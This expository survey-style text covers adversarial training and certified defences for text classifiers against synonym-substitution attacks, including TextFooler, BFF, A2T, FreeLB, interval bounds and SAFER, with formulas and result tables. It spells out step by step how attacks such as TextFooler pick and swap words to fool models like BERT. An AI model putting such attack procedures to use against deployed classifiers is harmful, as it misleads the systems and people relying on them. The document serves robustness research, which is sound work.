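Adversarial training searches for rewordings that the model gets wrong, whereas paraphrase augmentation includes many that it already handles. Nearly all the work on adversarial training up to 2022 reworded text only by replacing individual words with synonyms, because a program can list and search such rewrites.

### The min-max objective

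Let S(x) be the set of rewrites that an attack may make of x, such as every version with some words swapped for listed synonyms. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ],

where the average E runs over the training examples. The inner step holds θ fixed and finds the allowed rewrite with the highest loss. The outer step holds that rewrite fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two.

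The maximum loss matters because the average barely changes when only one of a review's 1,000 rewrites fools the classifier. With two labels, a classifier is right exactly when its cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in S(x) is below that, the classifier is right on every rewrite in the set, and the review counts toward robust accuracy.

In practice the inner step is approximate. A search covers a small part of S(x), so it may miss worse rewrites, and many attacks stop at the first rewrite that changes the prediction.

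The inner step takes fairly little compute for images. The gradient of the loss shows how to nudge every pixel at once, and a few such steps produce a damaging image. Words can't be changed by small amounts, since nothing lies halfway between "film" and "movie", so an attack on text has to try whole substitutions and run the model again for each one. Some search methods need tens of thousands of runs to produce a single rewrite, according to Yoo and Qi, whereas ordinary training runs the model forward and backward once per example in each pass through the data. Many attacks also need a second neural network to check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. One popular sentence encoder takes up to 9 GB of GPU memory, which leaves less for the model being trained.

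### How TextFooler rewrites a review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack. It needs only the model's output probabilities. One of their test sentences was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", a negative review. TextFooler works on such a sentence as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the probability of "negative" dropped from 0.95 to 0.70 without "contrived", that word's importance would be 0.25. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then sorts the words by importance and leaves out function words such as "the".
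2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 candidate synonyms. These are the nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and discards it if a sentence encoder rates the new version as too different in meaning.
4. It runs the model on the remaining versions. If any of them changes the prediction, it returns the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitution that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

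The result here was "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", which an LSTM classifier no longer labelled negative.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and ran the model 166 times per review. IMDB reviews, which are ten times as long, took 1,134 runs each. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking step, which chooses the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

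Some of the rewrites change the correct answer. Human judges gave the original and the rewrite the same label in 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from SNLI, an entailment dataset. Replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly affects the sentiment of a film review, but "a girl is running" does not follow from a sentence about a kid running. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) reports a worse case, in which the attack replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. Training on that sentence with its original label would teach the classifier to treat "unconvincing" as praise.

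### Offline augmentation and online training

The simplest way to train on such rewrites is offline. Researchers train a model, attack it on its own training examples, add the successful rewrites with their original labels, and train a new model on the enlarged set. Jin and colleagues did this with BERT and then ran TextFooler against the new model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change slightly more words, but still succeeded most of the time.

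One reason for the small gain is that these rewrites exploit the weaknesses of one model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, and TextFooler cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 5.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The second model classified 45.4% of the first model's adversarial test set correctly, but its accuracy was only 3.5% when they ran TextFooler against the second model itself. On IMDB, the second model's accuracy was 76.6% on the old rewrites and 1.6% on new ones.

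A sound test of a defence runs the attack again on every model it compares. A study that attacks only the original model and reuses those rewrites to test the defended one will report an improvement even if the defence does nothing. Si and colleagues found published papers that did this, and others that did not say which procedure they had used.

Online training generates rewrites against the current model as its parameters change. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of each training batch is original examples and half is new adversarial rewrites, so the search for rewrites has to run at every training step.

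### Ivgi and Berant's comparison

Ivgi and Berant compared offline and online training, using several search methods that all chose from the same set of rewrites. They found TextFooler's substitutions too permissive, so they used a smaller synonym dictionary. Each swap also had to keep the part of speech, stay close in meaning and not make the text much less predictable to the language model GPT-2. An attack could replace at most 10% of the words.

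They checked these limits with 25 graduate students in language processing, who labelled original texts and rewrites. On IMDB, the students were right on 98% of the originals and 96% of the rewrites from the strongest attack. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 89% and 83.5%, so some of those rewrites probably obscured the answer.

Even with these restrictions, an average IMDB review has about 10⁶⁴ permitted rewrites. It contains 97 replaceable words with an average of 3.6 synonyms each, so testing each single-word substitution takes about 350 runs of the model. A greedy search applies the best one, then must repeat the tests to choose the second.

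Ivgi and Berant's attack, best-first search over a factorized graph (BFF), needs fewer model runs because it splits each step in two. It first tries one random synonym at each position to find the most promising place for a change, then tries the other synonyms at that place. This takes about 100 runs, compared with 350 for the full comparison.

BFF can also return to an earlier version of the text. A greedy search makes the best substitution at each step and cannot undo it. BFF keeps a list of all the versions it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. In the paper's illustration, the best first substitution lowers this probability to 0.60 and the second best lowers it to 0.65, but only the second best leads to a rewrite that fools the model. A greedy search would miss this rewrite, but BFF finds it by returning to the 0.65 version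 once the other branch stops improving.

Ivgi and Berant let each attack run the model at most 1,000 times per example in training and 2,000 times in testing. They trained BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, and a large RoBERTa on BoolQ, where the attacks changed only the passage. They counted an example as robust if neither TextFooler's search nor BFF found a rewrite that fooled the model.

They also included random rewrites as a control. Offline, they added at most 12 random rewrites per example, without using the model to select them. Online, they drew 1,000 random rewrites per example and trained on the one for which the current model gave the correct label the lowest probability.

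| Training | Robust accuracy, SST-2 | Robust accuracy, IMDB | Robust accuracy, BoolQ | Training time on the three datasets, as a multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 1 random rewrite, offline | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.9 / 1.5 / 2.1 |
| 12 random rewrites, offline | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 6.3 / 11.5 / 13.2 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 3.0 / 56.1 / 8.6 |
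| BFF, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 5.4 / 60.0 / 63.2 |
| Random, online | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 14.8 / 249.3 / 280.4 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 3.9 / 58.0 / 28.1 |
| BFF, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 21.1 / 270.7 / 215.9 |

Online training with BFF nearly doubled robust accuracy on IMDB. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary training on the two film datasets and rose by one to two points on BoolQ. But training on IMDB took more than 260 times as long as ordinary training. Online training with TextFooler's faster search achieved about 70% of the robustness gain in roughly a fifth of the time.

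Adding twelve random rewrites per example did better than offline BFF on IMDB and about as well on the other two datasets, and it took a fraction of the time on IMDB and BoolQ. Ivgi and Berant conclude that offline search is a poor use of computation. Searched rewrites are still useful, because offline BFF adds only one per example and beat a single random rewrite on all three datasets, by ten points on BoolQ. Random rewrites have the advantage because each takes so little computation that a researcher can add many more of them.

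SST-2 provides little evidence about any of this. Its texts average nine words, so the 10% limit usually allows only one substitution, and every method finished within two points of the others. On the longer datasets, the online results come from one training run each because of the computation required, although the gaps on IMDB are too large to be explained by the random variation seen elsewhere in the study.

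### Results against other search methods

Ivgi and Berant also tested each model against individual attacks. One was a genetic algorithm, similar to the one Jia and colleagues used, that no model had been trained against. The table shows robust accuracy on IMDB, then BoolQ. Here the offline random model received one rewrite per example, the worst of 1,000 random draws.

| Training | Random attack | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic |
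|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 / 62.1 | 70.2 / 67.7 | 49.9 / 50.2 | 54.1 / 52.0 |
| Random, offline | 74.8 / 70.9 | 74.7 / 72.0 | 52.9 / 59.4 | 59.1 / 62.0 |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7 / 71.0 | 77.5 / 75.0 | 52.5 / 61.5 | 56.7 / 63.4 |
| BFF, offline | 75.4 / 70.9 | 76.9 / 74.8 | 58.6 / 64.7 | 64.1 / 65.2 |
| Random, online | 87.0 / 71.5 | 76.4 / 72.6 | 68.5 / 60.1 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1 / 73.4 | 84.2 / 74.8 | 69.7 / 65.3 | 73.7 / 67.4 |
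| BFF, online | 87.0 / 75.1 | 84.9 / 76.1 | 79.0 / 69.0 | 81.9 / 70.3 |

Every online model improved against every attack. The one trained with BFF had the best or joint best score in each column, and it resisted TextFooler slightly better than the model trained on TextFooler's rewrites. Its robust accuracy on IMDB against the genetic attack rose from 54.1% to 81.9%. Offline training was less dependable, as the offline TextFooler model gained seven points on IMDB against TextFooler but lost five against random rewrites.

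The choice of attack also changes how robust an undefended model appears. On IMDB, ordinary BERT kept 70.2% accuracy under TextFooler's search and 49.9% under BFF. Counting a success by either attack lowered its accuracy to 41.2%, so TextFooler's search fooled BERT on some reviews where BFF failed.

All four attacks choose from the same synonyms, under the same filters and 10% limit, so the results show transfer only between methods of searching the same set of rewrites. A model could do well in every column and still fail on a synonym missing from the dictionary, or on a sentence with its clauses reversed. Ivgi and Berant left transfer to other sets of rewrites for future work. With TextFooler's original, less restricted set, both attacks succeeded against the ordinary models almost every time.

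### A2T and cheaper attacks

Yoo and Qi wanted an attack fast enough to repeat throughout training. Their method, Attacking to Training (A2T), keeps TextFooler's general procedure but ranks the words differently. TextFooler runs the model once for each word it deletes. A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding eᵢ and takes its size as the importance:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{eᵢ} L(θ, x, y)‖₁.

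One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every word. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to a word, but not whether any available synonym will raise the loss. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes this weakness, but also cites tests in which gradient ranking performed about as well as the alternatives. *TextGrad* (2022) uses gradients more fully by treating the choice of positions and substitutes as continuous variables, optimising both together, and then sampling actual words from the result.

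TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and a smaller network for checking similarity brought it down to 5,988. Yoo and Qi saved more time by generating new rewrites only once per pass through the data, and only for a number of examples equal to 20% of the training set. In their tests on IMDB, attacking more examples did not make the model more robust. This schedule falls between offline and online training. It starts after one pass of ordinary training, so the model is reasonably competent when the first attacks are generated.

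They then tested the trained models on four attacks not used in training. TextFooler takes its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as A2T, and BAE takes them from BERT. PWWS uses WordNet, and PSO uses HowNet, another dictionary of word meanings. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training (lower is better). MR is a set of short film reviews.

| Test attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
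|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

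This is a wider test than Ivgi and Berant's, because the attacks use different sources of synonyms. The gains carried over to these attacks on IMDB. On the other datasets most gains were small, with PSO on Yelp the main exception. TextFooler became slightly more successful on Yelp. A2T training lowered the success rate in nearly every case, as Yoo and Qi stress, but an attack that still succeeds on 92% of SNLI examples leaves little practical robustness.

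The weak result on TextFooler is likely due to the strict filters Yoo and Qi gave their own attack, A2T. The model trained only on conservative substitutions and was then tested on looser ones. The source of synonyms cannot explain the result, because A2T and TextFooler use the same one. Some of the looser rewrites also change the correct label, and a model should not be trained to keep its original answer on those.

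Yoo and Qi compared A2T with back-translation, adding about the same number of examples with each method. On IMDB, back-translation lowered the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the improvement from adversarial training, without searching for rewrites that fool the model. On SNLI, it lowered the success rate by only 5 points, compared with 38 for A2T.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that took its substitutes from BERT. It protected models well against BAE, which also takes its substitutes from BERT, but lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%. Ordinary A2T lowered it only to 90.2% and slightly raised clean accuracy on the other three datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's substitutes change the meaning too often.

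### Mixing examples to cover more rewrites

Even a fast attack supplies only a few of the possible rewrites. Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the space by also training on blends of examples. Their method, adversarial and mixup data augmentation (AMDA), adds adversarial rewrites offline, then picks random pairs from the enlarged training set and combines their hidden vectors h and labels:

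ĥ = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ,  ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, a blend of a positive and a negative review has the target (0.8, 0.2). The pair can contain originals, rewrites or one of each. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out the connection with ordinary adversarial training, since setting λ to 0 leaves only the rewrites if each original is paired with its own rewrite.

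The table shows accuracy under fresh attacks for the version that mixes one vector per text.

| Model and dataset | Attack | Ordinary | Rewrites only | Mixing only | Both (AMDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.8% | 27.2% | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| | TextFooler | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.2% | 25.8% | 32.0% | 60.9% |
| | TextFooler | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 17.4% |
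| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.4% | 25.3% | 31.5% | 41.9% |
| | TextFooler | 5.4% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.1% | 24.8% | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| | TextFooler | 6.4% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 49.2% |

AMDA did best in every row, and clean accuracy changed by about one point at most. Adding rewrites alone gave small gains and sometimes made RoBERTa worse, which fits the poor offline results of the other studies. The IMDB figures come from only 488 reviews, so gaps of a few points there mean little.

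PWWS and TextFooler generated both the training and test rewrites, so Si and colleagues did not test AMDA on an unseen attack. The exception was the models trained with mixing alone, which used no rewrites in training. These models became more robust in all eight rows, by 13 points or more for RoBERTa on IMDB. But mixing alone did not help on AG News, a topic classification dataset, where it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy under both attacks.

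Si and colleagues also tried generating new rewrites at every pass through the data, which worked much worse than generating them once. RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 7.7% with new rewrites at every pass and 16.8% with rewrites generated once. They suggest that the model is so weak early in training that easy rewrites fool it, and that it learns little from these. Ivgi and Berant found online training better, even though their online models also started without prior training on the task. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Ivgi and Berant renewed their rewrites at every step and did not mix examples, and their online version of BFF beat the offline one by less than a point on SST-2. The large advantage of online training appeared on longer texts, where Si and colleagues did not make the comparison.

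### Perturbing word embeddings

A cheaper approach avoids the search over words altogether and perturbs their embeddings, which can change gradually. If X is the sequence of embeddings for a text, the objective becomes

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ],

where δ is a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner step can now follow the gradient, as it does for images. It moves δ a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, shrinks δ back to size ε if it has grown too large, and repeats this K times.

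*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) brought the technique to text. On IMDB, it reduced an LSTM's test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, compared with 7.20% for random perturbations. A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It uses a KL consistency loss on perturbed embeddings, like the searched version that Cheng and colleagues tested. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) writes this loss as an average over labelled and unlabelled texts. In the 2016 study, virtual adversarial training with unlabelled reviews included reduced the error to 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random perturbations.

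*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the gradient for θ over all K steps, so the model learns from K perturbed copies of each text. The usual method uses only the gradient at the final δ. Each step already runs the network forward and backward to improve δ, and the same backward pass can supply the gradient for θ with almost no extra computation.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on the original text and added a penalty for the largest change in output near it:

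R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε} [KL(f(x̃ᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ)) + KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ))].

Here x is the text's embedding and x̃ is its perturbed version. SMART has a second penalty that discourages large changes to the model's outputs in any single update.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no sentence, because BERT's vocabulary is a finite set of points in a 768-dimensional space and X + δ almost always lies between them. SMART lets each coordinate move by at most 0.00001, so a word's vector can shift by no more than about 0.0003, far too little to reach another word. A synonym swap moves one or two word vectors much further and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' adversary can make changes that no text edit can, but it is strictly stronger than one that edits text, as they call it, only if the permitted region also includes the synonyms. A small region around the original does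 not include them.

These methods were designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test sets, and they did. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of a group of large RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on RTE, a small entailment dataset, from 63.5% to 71.2%. The search for damaging perturbations contributed little to that gain, since SMART still reached 70.8% without its smoothness penalty. On MNLI, a much larger entailment dataset, the penalty accounted for most of the 1.1-point gain.

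Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, adapted the idea to questions about a passage. Standard embedding perturbation changes each occurrence of a word separately. Their method uses one perturbation for all of a word's occurrences in the passage and another for those in the question, because the word has the same meaning throughout but the two texts have different roles. It raised RoBERTa's exact match score on SQuAD from 84.7 to 85.9, compared with 85.6 for standard embedding perturbation. Both methods also helped on passages with an added distracting sentence.

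These scores don't measure resistance to rewording, but Ivgi and Berant's experiment did, and it included FreeLB. FreeLB raised robust accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% on SST-2, from 41.2% to 62.5% on IMDB and from 50.0% to 55.8% on BoolQ. These gains contradict their statement, in a review of earlier work, that embedding methods had not improved robust accuracy. FreeLB's robust accuracy was well below that of online BFF, but on IMDB it did better than every offline method and took only 1.8 times as long as ordinary training.

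The FreeLB models had never trained on synonym substitutions, so this improvement is more clearly transfer than most gains from training on rewrites. It may depend on Ivgi and Berant's choice not to limit the total size of δ, which let the perturbations move further from the original words than a small fixed ε would allow.

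## Training against every substitution in a fixed synonym list

A model trained on rewrites found by a search may still fail on those the search missed. Certified training replaces the search with an upper bound on the loss over every permitted combination of word substitutions, and trains the model to lower that bound. If the bound for a text is low enough, no combination can change the model's answer.

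### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used a technique from computer vision called interval bound propagation. For each word of a text, they allowed up to eight substitutes, the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart. They then took the lowest and highest value that any permitted word w has in each coordinate j of its embedding φ(w):

ℓⱼ = min_w φ(w)ⱼ,  uⱼ = max_w φ(w)ⱼ.

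These intervals form a box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words.

Suppose the input is "great film", each word has one substitute, and each embedding has two coordinates. A linear scorer subtracts each word's second coordinate from its first and adds the two results. It classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| great | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.0 |
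| fine | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| film | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| movie | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 |

The four possible phrasings score between 0.9 and 1.3. Interval bounds give a guarantee without scoring any of them. The box for the first word runs from 1.0 to 2.0 in one coordinate and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other, and the box for the second word from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.2 to 0.3. The lowest score anywhere in the boxes combines the low end of each first coordinate with the high end of each second coordinate:

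(1.0 − 1.0) + (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.1.

The bound is above zero, so every phrasing gets the label "positive". But it is well below the true minimum of 0.9, because the corner (1.0, 1.0) of the first box does not correspond to any word. If the scorer subtracted another 0.5 from every total, all four phrasings would still be positive, but the bound would fall to −0.4 and the method could not certify the label. A model can therefore be robust on a text that the method fails to certify.

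In a neural network, the same calculation runs layer by layer. For a linear function a·z + b with z between ℓ and u, the output lies within μ ± r, where μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2. For a function that never decreases, such as tanh, the output bounds are its values at ℓ and u. LSTMs also multiply intervals, and the smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of the endpoints. Each step treats its inputs as if they could vary independently, so the bounds can get looser from layer to layer.

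The last layer yields an upper bound L̄ on the loss, and training minimises

(1 − κ) L(θ, x, y) + κ L̄(θ, x, y),

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. If the scorer turned its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, the loss on "great film" would be 0.24 and the upper bound 0.64, just under the 0.69 at which a two-label classifier can start to err.

Jia and colleagues needed two adjustments to make this work. They started training with shrunken boxes and gradually enlarged them, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by five points. They also had the network transform its pretrained word vectors before computing the boxes, so it could learn to fit near-synonyms into small boxes. Without that transformation, they could not certify a convolutional network (CNN) on more than 52.2% of IMDB reviews, which is about the accuracy of giving every review the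 same label.

### What certified training gains and costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test items on which the bound proves the model correct under every listed substitution. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as accuracy under attack. The table compares certified training with ordinary training and with augmentation that adds four random rewrites per example.

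| Dataset and model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | Random rewrites | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| | Random rewrites | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | Random rewrites | 68.5% | 7.7% |
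| | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the CNN with certified training, robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.8 points. For the CNN trained on random rewrites, it is between 0.3% and 35.2%. On SNLI, training on random rewrites came much closer to certified training. SNLI sentences are short and have far fewer possible rewrites than a film review.

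Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The CNN correctly classified only 86% of its training reviews, and a deeper or wider network did no better.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) tested a much cruder defence, which treats all words linked by chains of near-synonyms as the same word. Jia and colleagues had rejected this scheme because it merges "good" with "bad". Listed substitutions cannot affect such a model, and its accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% with or without an attack. Certified training scored about three points higher under attack and ten points higher on clean text.

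Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, a much smaller slowdown than Ivgi and Berant reported for online adversarial training. Checking 1,000 reviews by computing certificates took 5 seconds, while checking them with the genetic attack took over three hours.

### Random substitution and voting

Random substitution works with any classifier, unlike interval bounds, which require access to every layer of the network. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms before the model reads the text, both in training and in use. On IMDB, this raised an LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 26.3% to 82.2% but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 88.8% to 87.0%. Adding PWWS rewrites to the training data instead gave only 29.3% under attack.

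Some of that gain may come from making the attack's search less reliable. PWWS chooses substitutions by comparing the model's outputs, which now vary between runs on the same text. The defense offers no guarantee against an attack that averages the outputs over many runs.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, derived a guarantee from random substitution. Their classifier labels many random copies of a text X and returns the label with the most votes. In each copy, every word gives way to a random choice from its set of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself. A synonym has a similar set, so swapping it in changes the distribution of copies only a little. If qᵢ is the smallest share of word i's set that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms, no combination of swaps can change any label's share of the votes by more than

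q_X = 1 − Πᵢ qᵢ.

The leading label is therefore safe if its lead exceeds 2q_X. If a text has five replaceable words with 98% overlap each, q_X is about 0.10 and a lead of 20 percentage points is enough. With 50 such words, q_X is about 0.64 and no lead is large enough, so the sets must overlap almost completely for long texts.

Larger synonym sets overlap more but include words that are less closely related. With 20 words per set, a CNN on IMDB had a clean accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words per set, these were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000, both were below 68%.

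In the same test, interval bound propagation certified 79.7% of reviews. Ye and colleagues also certified 87.4% of reviews with BERT, to which they could not apply the interval method. On Amazon reviews, their CNN reached only 24.9%, against 14.0% for interval bounds. The guarantee is statistical, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, and it applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the classifier. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the same kind of voting to large language models.

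### Training over the convex hull of synonyms

Much of a box is far from any real word. The convex hull of a word's synonyms is the smallest convex region that contains all their embeddings, and every point in it is a weighted average of them:

v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ v(sⱼ),  with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

For two words, the hull is the line segment between them. In the "great film" example, the lowest score in the hulls is 0.9, which is also the true worst case.

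Dong and colleagues' method, adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), uses gradients to find synonym weights that push the model's output away from its output for the original text, then trains on the result with a KL consistency loss. An average of several synonyms is not a word, so a penalty on the entropy of the weights steers the search towards a single synonym. The penalty raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) introduced an earlier method that starts its gradient search from random points in an enlarged hull.

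The table shows Dong and colleagues' results on IMDB. The ball is a region of fixed radius around each word, as in ordinary embedding perturbation.

| Region used in training | LSTM: clean | Genetic | PWWS | CNN: clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
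| Convex hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The hull's advantage over the box was largest for the LSTM, where interval bounds pass through one step per word and can loosen the most. But ASCC can't certify robustness, because its gradient search can miss the worst point. It also lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%, while raising accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

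Much of ASCC's protection seems to come from its word embeddings. Dong and colleagues copied the embeddings from an ASCC model into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest of the network normally. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. A plausible reason is that ASCC moves the embeddings of listed synonyms closer together. If so, they would give little protection against synonyms missing from the list.

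### A benchmark with separate synonym lists

In all these experiments, the attacker used the defender's synonym list or one much like it. *Searching for an Effective Defender* compared defences for BERT without giving them the attacker's list. It also placed four limits on every attack:

- The rewrite must have a similarity score of at least 0.84 with the original, according to a sentence encoder.
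- Each word has at most 50 candidate substitutes.
- The attack can change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in an AG News article, which is much shorter.
- It can run the model at most 50 times per word of the text.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under two of the three attacks. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT. RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, so it needs no synonym list.

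| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial rewrites, offline | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Dirichlet neighbourhood | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
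| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best in every test except BERT-Attack on AG News. This variant of FreeLB, introduced by the benchmark, removes the limit on the size of the embedding perturbation and takes more steps to find the perturbation. In a separate comparison on AG News, removing a tight limit raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% but did not help against BERT-Attack. This supports the idea that FreeLB did well in Ivgi and Berant's experiment because they had not limited the perturbation either.

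Defences built on synonym lists lost most of their advantage in the benchmark, which did not include interval bound propagation. On IMDB, ASCC did about as well as adding adversarial rewrites to the training data offline.

When the defences used the attacker's synonym list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for the Dirichlet method and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Accuracy rose even though the separate lists were already similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. All three defences were still less accurate under attack than FreeLB++, which uses no list.

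How SAFER combined the predictions for its random copies mattered even more. The figures above come from averaging the classifier's raw scores, but counting votes, as in the original method, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. According to the benchmark, this is because a single substitution rarely changes the vote, which leaves the attack with little to guide its search. An attack designed for voting might do much better, so the 78.6% is weak evidence of robustness.

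### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise a network's sensitivity directly. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input coordinate j, an upper limit on the size of the derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ over all inputs. If a substitution changes the embeddings by δ, then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

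Training minimises (1 − β) times the cross-entropy loss plus β times the sum of all the entries of M. For a CNN, these entries depend only on the filter weights, so training requires no search or synonym list. Training an LSTM this way took 25 seconds per pass through IMDB, compared with nearly five minutes using interval bounds.

The bound can be loose because it ignores changes that cancel out. In the "great film" example, replacing both words lowers the score by 0.4, but the matrix allows for a drop of 2.0, which is too large to certify the label.

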